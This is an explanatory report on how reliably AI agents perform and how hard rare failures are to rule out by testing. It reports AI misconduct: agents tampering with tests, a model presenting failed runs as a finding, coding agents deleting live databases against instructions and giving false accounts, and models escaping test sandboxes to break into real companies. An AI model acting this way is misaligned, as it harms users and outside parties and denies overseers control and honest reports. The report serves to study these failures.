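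One likely reason is how models are trained. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. If developers couldn't check answers cheaply during training, deployers probably can't do so in use either, so agents may be least reliable where verification costs the most.

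Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their measured performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests, since code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

Naam (2026) tries to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about research work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Dividing the 10-hour horizon in the table by 33 would leave 18 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capabilities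 instead of using METR's own measurements, and the reconstruction could account for some of the gap. But even if the comparison exaggerates the gap several times over, a benchmark horizon is not a reliable forecast for a deployer's own workplace.

Cheating can also distort the measured success rate, because an agent can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer or tampering with the test. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding the scores. If an agent passes four of six runs and two of those passes turn out to be cheats, its success rate on that task falls from 67 to 33 per cent.

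### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A deployer rarely runs a task only once. A refund agent may handle nearly the same complaint hundreds of times, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will handle it the same way each time. Researchers use two similar-looking measures for this. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

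$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

and a benchmark averages these over its tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues add a third measure, outcome consistency. For each task, they calculate $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, and average the results over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

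Suppose one agent always completes the same eight of ten tasks and never the other two, while a second agent completes each of the ten tasks 80 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Always the same eight tasks | Each task 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The inconsistent agent is better for a programmer who can run it five times and keep whichever answer passes the tests, but worse for a deployer whose agent issues a refund on every attempt, because almost any ticket could go wrong. pass^k also falls quickly for agents that look dependable. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of attempts has a 37 per cent chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

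Real agents seem to fall between these two. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency must therefore have been at least about 0.67. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six attempts at fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks.

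This suggests that Ord's model describes individual tasks poorly, though it may still describe the average over many tasks. It is also fairly good news for deployers, since a pilot can find the tasks at which an agent always fails. Tasks at which an agent only sometimes succeeds are more dangerous, because it may pass the pilot and fail later.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser's Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the 26 verified ones.

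Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output of models that allowed it, so variation had to come mostly from sources such as server load. They also reworded every instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20 per cent of the time, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence, and a separate language model checked the record for broken rules.

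They calculated twelve metrics from these runs, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The scores below are the lowest and highest among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the team publishes alongside the paper.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
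| Consistency | Mix of actions | Which kinds of action the agent takes | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of those actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Time, cost and computing used | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success when formats and names change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success when the instruction is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
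| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence against actual success | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence in successes against confidence in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Overall accuracy of the stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

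Consistency was low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and they varied less in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. But an agent can also score high on consistency by failing regularly. This is the main reason the least accurate agent on the tracker, which completes only 16.7 per cent of its tasks, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency.

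An early version of the paper made outcomes look even less consistent. Its formula overestimated the variation between runs, so any task with both successes and failures among its five runs scored zero. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds on four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on two of five scores 0.04. The scores in the table use the correction, and the researchers still describe outcome consistency as low.

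Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models were well calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination is more useful to a deployer that wants to review only doubtful cases. It measures how often an agent is more confident in a success than in a failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence after every task, and succeeds on 80 per cent of them, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer choose what to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80 per cent, has a discrimination score of only 0.54, so sending its less confident answers to a person would work little better than choosing answers to review at random.

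Most agents coped well when tools failed or data formats changed, but rewording an instruction caused more trouble. This is a concern for agents that deal with customers, who will phrase the same refund request in many different ways.

Newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity and severe ones as rare, which may be slightly generous. They weight violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and nine of the 15 agents on the tracker have an average weight above 0.5. However, the averages for the most compliant agents are noisy because they are based on very few violations.

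Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed on both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the last models added to the evaluation, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The study covers a narrow range of work, with only two benchmarks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the scores. Some agents also found GAIA's answers, either in a file the scaffold left accessible or on websites that had copied the benchmark, until the researchers blocked both. The study predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

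### Tests of newer models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

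In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. No error message flagged the wrong setting, and a manager who read only the conclusion would have believed the false finding.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, then the top two models on Epoch's own index of general capability, so even the highest-ranked models could not do the work unsupervised.

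The 65 per cent average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the October round because Fable 5.1 was already good enough at it, producing an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch is also one small organisation with high standards for research and writing, so its results may not carry over to a company whose agents only update customer records.

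OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports more encouraging results on a different aspect of reliability. One test examined whether a model given a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, compared with 0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0 to 2.4 per cent.

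Success rates are also harder to interpret when a model oversteps its permissions. If an agent completes a task by attacking something it shouldn't, an automatic scorer may record a success that the deployer would consider a disaster. For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, a higher success rate on difficult tasks could even mean that it oversteps more often.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall from 48 to 0 per cent. But the test covered one kind of task, and GPT-6 Astra's developer, OpenAI, built it in response to a known incident. The true rate could still be above zero, since even 300 trials without a violation would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, so violations might be rarer but harder to spot.

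### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The Princeton team reads its results as evidence that reliability lags behind capability and needs separate work. The Epoch trials fit this view, since models with near-perfect scores on some very hard benchmarks still produced work that an employer would send back. METR's finding that agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones also fits.

Reliability may also follow capability, and agents may look worse than they are because researchers rarely hold people to the same standard. The Princeton scores give the first idea some support. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable, and across all 15 the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Overall reliability varies much less between agents than accuracy does, but this is weak evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent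 can score well for consistency by failing every time, and for robustness by doing as badly with broken tools as with working ones, so the reliability score starts high and has less room to rise. However, some of the correlation may come from how the metrics work, because an overconfident agent gets a better Brier score just by being right more often.

METR's data also support this second view. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. If the 99 per cent horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach today's 50 per cent horizon in about two to three years, based on the table above.

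Comparing agents with people would probably narrow the gap further. The fair comparison for a deployer is with the person who would otherwise do the job. METR's human times come only from successful attempts, although some of its professionals failed. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. But when Epoch compared models with the standard it applies to its own employees, the models fell short.

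Calibration and rule-following have improved a lot, while consistency and discrimination have barely moved, and neither view explains the difference. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for the parts that improved, and the drop in overstepping between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits that explanation. General capability alone seems unlikely to have produced the drop, since a more capable model is also better at attacking targets it should leave alone. If this explanation is right, how reliable agents become will depend partly on what developers choose to work on, and therefore on what their customers will pay for.

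These results all concern fairly frequent failures. The hypothetical refund agent broke even at one tail failure in about 23,000 tickets, and none of these tests could detect a failure that rare. In the Princeton study, five plain runs of all 191 tasks come to 955 attempts per model. A model that did something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts would have about a 91 per cent chance of completing all of them without doing so. With a 40-hour horizon and $\beta$ at 1, METR's curve implies that an agent would fail as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts only on tasks that take a person 14 seconds or less, but nobody has tested this prediction.

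## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

A deployer that runs its agent on 1,000 test tasks and sees no tail failure has learned only that such failures are not very common. If the agent fails on each task with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $n$ tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5 per cent chance:

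$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the deployer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, that limit is about one failure in 333 tasks.

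The hypothetical refund agent should work unattended only if it corrupts the payment records less than once in 60,000 tickets. Showing that it is this reliable takes 3 × 60,000 = 180,000 tickets without a failure. The agent would break even unattended at one failure in 23,000 tickets, and showing that it is at least that reliable takes about 70,000 tickets without a failure.

If the agent fails once during the test, the bound becomes the failure rate at which the chance of no more than one failure is 5 per cent, or about 4.74/n. One failure in 180,000 tickets therefore gives a bound of about one in 38,000, and the agent would have to reach about 285,000 tickets without a second failure to meet the target. A deployer that plans to extend the test this way also gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 60,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing at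 180,000 tickets and a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing at 285,000, so the deployer's confidence is about 92 per cent rather than 95.

An agent that fails on one ticket in 100,000 is safe enough to work unattended, but it would probably fail the test, because it has only a 17 per cent chance of handling 180,000 tickets without a failure. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 800,000, which is one-thirteenth of the target rate.

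### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Aviation has a much stricter target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

The target of one failure per billion flight hours dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They set a limit of one per ten million hours for all catastrophic system failures combined, assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided the limit equally among them. The target therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and it was calculated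 from round numbers.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running continuously would take 114,155 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

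Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this with test data from a command and control system. As total running time grew almost 12-fold, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six other programs and found that, even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

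Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further period $t$ after a clean period $t_0$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 180,000 clean tickets, this observer would see a 50 per cent chance that the next 180,000 will also be clean, and only a 15 per cent chance that the next million will be. The observer would need good evidence from outside the test to be much more confident. But Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual evidence, such as a developer's past successes, supports only modest claims.

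Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of the 1.14 million years that a fast system would need. They considered this exception irrelevant to flight control, but it is relevant to many agents. A deployer can run thousands of simulated refunds in parallel, so testing 180,000 tickets costs money but doesn't take centuries.

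When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but thought the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and its scoring could be trusted. If the scoring misses a tenth of tail failures, the refund agent needs 200,000 clean tickets instead of 180,000. If the simulated payment system can't break in the way the real one can, no number of clean tickets can show that failures of that kind are rare.

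### What aviation relies on besides testing

Aircraft designers must assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely, and must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. They add backups and crew warnings, isolate systems from one another, and limit the damage a fault can do. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for setting requirements and checking the design against them. The process is more rigorous for systems whose malfunction would be more serious.

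Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that following good practice doesn't show that software meets a numerical target. The FAA's defence is that aircraft have been acceptably safe in service, which is why it has kept the Concorde numbers. That record is good evidence that the whole combination of backups, crews and careful design works, but it doesn't show that any particular new piece of software is reliable.

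British nuclear regulators were more cautious. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from other protection. A deployer can also rely on other protection. If it limits the refund agent's worst failure to 10,000 dollars, the agent can work unattended at a failure rate of up to one in 6,000, and demonstrating this takes 18,000 tickets without a failure instead of 180,000.

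### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They compared the cars with American drivers, whose 2013 rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They imagined a fleet of 100 test cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

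| What the test must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

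The first row applies the rule of three: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. The last row assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, detecting the improvement would take 215 billion miles.

The calculation assumes that a car's failure rate is constant and that the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic because the human rate is an estimate and changes over time. In 1994, for example, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. A large commercial fleet can cover these distances much sooner than 100 test cars, but its passengers and other road users then bear the risk of the test.

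### Why the arithmetic is too generous to agents

The rule of three assumes that test tasks resemble live ones. Suppose the refund agent corrupts records only on foreign-currency tickets, once in every 2,000 of them. If such tickets make up 1 per cent of the test, the agent fails once in 200,000 test tickets and has a 41 per cent chance of passing. If they make up 10 per cent of live work, it fails once in 20,000 live tickets and loses money if left unattended. A fraudster who finds a request that works will send it again, which also changes the mix of live tickets. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their reliability tests.

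The rule also assumes independent trials. If the agent corrupts records only when a bank's system behaves oddly, and the odd behaviour affects every ticket that day, then 180,000 tickets over 60 days count as only 60 trials. The deployer can conclude only that the chance of a bad day is below about 5 per cent.

Multiplying two moderate failure rates to prove a very low one also doesn't work if the failures are correlated. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tickets and a second model checking its work misses one mistake in 1,000, the pair fails once in a million tickets only if the two err independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, according to Littlewood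 and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Two language models trained on similar data could easily fail on the same inputs too.

Unlike most software, an agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it behaves better in tests, even a million simulated tickets without a failure would be little evidence that it rarely fails on live ones. Reviewing the agent's work on real tickets reduces this problem, although it may also behave differently when it expects a review.

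Model updates weaken the evidence from earlier testing. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a fix for a known fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. The FAA requires manufacturers to assess, at least, how a modification affects the existing safety assessment, which may still be valid or may need redoing.

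Reusing old test results after a change is harder to justify for a language model than for an aircraft. Engineers can replace one pump and show that it barely interacts with anything else, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on tasks that the developer never meant to affect. Old results are probably still partly informative after a small update, but a deployer has no reliable way to decide how much weight to give them, so the cautious choice is to restart testing from zero.

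### Partial remedies

A staged release gives the agent a few live tickets at first and more as it handles them without failing. Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is one in 10,000 tickets. Running 180,000 tickets unattended would cause about 18 tail failures and $1.8 million of damage, while a deployer that stopped at the first failure would lose about $100,000. But staging works only if the deployer notices failures quickly, and it doesn't reduce the number of tickets needed to show that failures are rare. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion should expect a 50% chance of a failure each time the total number of tickets doubles.

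Near misses provide data sooner than disasters because they are more common, but using them to shorten a test may require testing the safeguard separately. Suppose the refund agent tries to overwrite payment records once in 2,000 tickets, and a database check blocks the attempts. To keep tail failures below one in 60,000 tickets, the check must let through fewer than one attempt in 30. By the rule of three, showing this takes 90 blocked attempts in a row. The agent would need about 180,000 tickets to make that many attempts, which is no fewer than in the original test. Testing the check separately with a few hundred artificial attempts, and running the agent on 20,000 ordinary tickets, could replace most of the original test if the artificial attempts resemble the agent's own.

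The ratio of near misses to disasters can also differ between people and machines. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures. Driverless cars may crash in different ways, so a low crash rate is encouraging but doesn't establish that their death rate is low.

A formal proof can show that software has a property for every possible input, so it doesn't rely on a sample of tests. It suits the simple software around an agent better than the agent's own judgement. For example, engineers might prove that the payment service rejects every refund above 50 dollars that the agent requests. But a proof applies to a formal description of the software, which may leave out something important. The agent could still send 2,000 wrong refunds of 50 dollars each and lose 100,000 dollars without breaking the proved rule.

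Testers use stress tests to look for severe failures directly. If a physical structure survives an overload, engineers can infer that it will survive ordinary loads, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events. They considered stress testing more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. If testers get the refund agent to corrupt records with an elaborate request, the deployer still doesn't know how often real customers will trigger the fault.

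### Estimating rare model failures from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, instead of just counting how often it did. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Such forecasts can still miss a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the sample.

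Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful answers. Researchers draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and estimate the original model's failure rate as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{m(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $m$ and $q$ are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each harmful answer is 10,000 times less likely under the original. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 harmful answers, for an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or one in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 100,000 answers to find a single failure.

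The estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong in any one sample if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the altered model almost never produces, most estimates will be about half the true failure rate, with no sign of the error.

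In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using an altered one. They devote more computation to partly written answers that seem, from the model's internal representations, to be heading towards a failure. This was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. However, a deployer that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal representations, so the developer would have to run the method.

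*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", and the latest comparison, *PosteriorBench* (2026), supports this. It tests methods for training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until the behaviour appears and then trains on those examples. The baseline needs real failures, which take many samples to find when they are rare. Much of this research also concerns harmful text, so a deployer would still have to estimate how often an agent takes a harmful action on live work.

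### The cost of proof per task

If the deployer of the refund agent tests it by having people review its work on live tickets, at $1.50 a ticket, a run of 180,000 tickets without a failure costs $270,000 in reviewers' time. If the developer replaces the model every three months and the deployer repeats the test each time, the testing cost per ticket depends on how many tickets the agent handles in those three months.

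| Tickets per quarter | Share under review | Average review cost per ticket (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100% | 1.50 |
| 250,000 | 72% | 1.08 |
| 2,500,000 | 7% | 0.11 |

These figures assume that the agent never fails during the test, and even then the smallest deployer could not finish a test before the next update. A developer could pool evidence from many such customers and spread the cost among them, but the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, as Littlewood and Strigini warned. The small deployer might do better to limit the loss from the worst failure to 10,000 dollars. It would then need only 18,000 tickets without a failure, and could finish the test in about a third of the quarter.

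## What agent failures have cost so far

Testing can seldom show that a tail failure is rare enough, so deployers also have to learn from failures that have already happened. Companies and users have described several in detail. They usually agree on what was damaged but often disagree about who was at fault, and they rarely give a figure for the cost.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, a platform that hosts apps and provides an AI agent to write them. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days, and the app's database held executive contacts. The agent could access the live database as well as the code. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the database.

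The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback had worked after all. According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, the false answer delayed the recovery, and the agent had also produced fake data and test results. A user who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data.

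NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive offered him a refund and promised an investigation. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did something similar to PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where changes are tested before they go live. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access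 to everything else in the company's account with its host, Railway. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had approved it. Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited destructive commands.

The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

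Railway later recovered all the data from off-site disaster backups, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that more limited tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered.

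In February 2026, a coding agent moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure worked from an outdated record of what existed and deleted the live database along with its automatic snapshots. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that the data came back a day later from a snapshot that support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, held internally. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a first-hand account by Alexey Grigorev. The account's title includes a rare financial detail, that he now pays AWS 10 per cent more.

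### Outages at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS customers in one region lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the outage was caused by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment.

Amazon disputes this and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it now requires peer review for access to live systems. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because an agent with too much access can carry out a bad decision that a narrower role would have blocked. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but deployers can't tell from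 this whether a person would have been as likely to do so.

Amazon's retail site then had several outages in March 2026. NDTV reports that one on 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. An outage three days later led to 6.3 million lost orders. Some of those shoppers presumably ordered later, so fewer sales were lost than orders. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages, but acknowledges that an AI tool contributed to one. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so having a person between the AI and the live system did not prevent the failure.

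A company's account of what caused an outage can also change as it is written up. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting where it was to be discussed. NDTV describes a new rule requiring two people to review engineers' work, while Amazon denies introducing new approvals for engineers working with AI tools. Both could be true if the rule covers all critical changes, with or without AI.

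### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Four developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed first, on 21 July. Its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models also entered OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

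Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and gained access to credentials and several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran in about an hour, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it identified the target as real.

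In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic's first search had missed. A broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

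Meta and Google had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's to a configuration error, as at Anthropic. Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May but reportedly retrieved nothing (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in all three developers' cases. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), whereas Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and the firm. Whichever account is right, a shared supplier can cause correlated failures even among developers whose models are different.

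Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem. It has since tightened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements for outside testers. These incidents are weak evidence about ordinary deployment, because the models had instructions to attack something and Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards it adds to released products. But the affected companies, which had no part in the tests, still had to investigate and repair the damage.

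### What made the losses large

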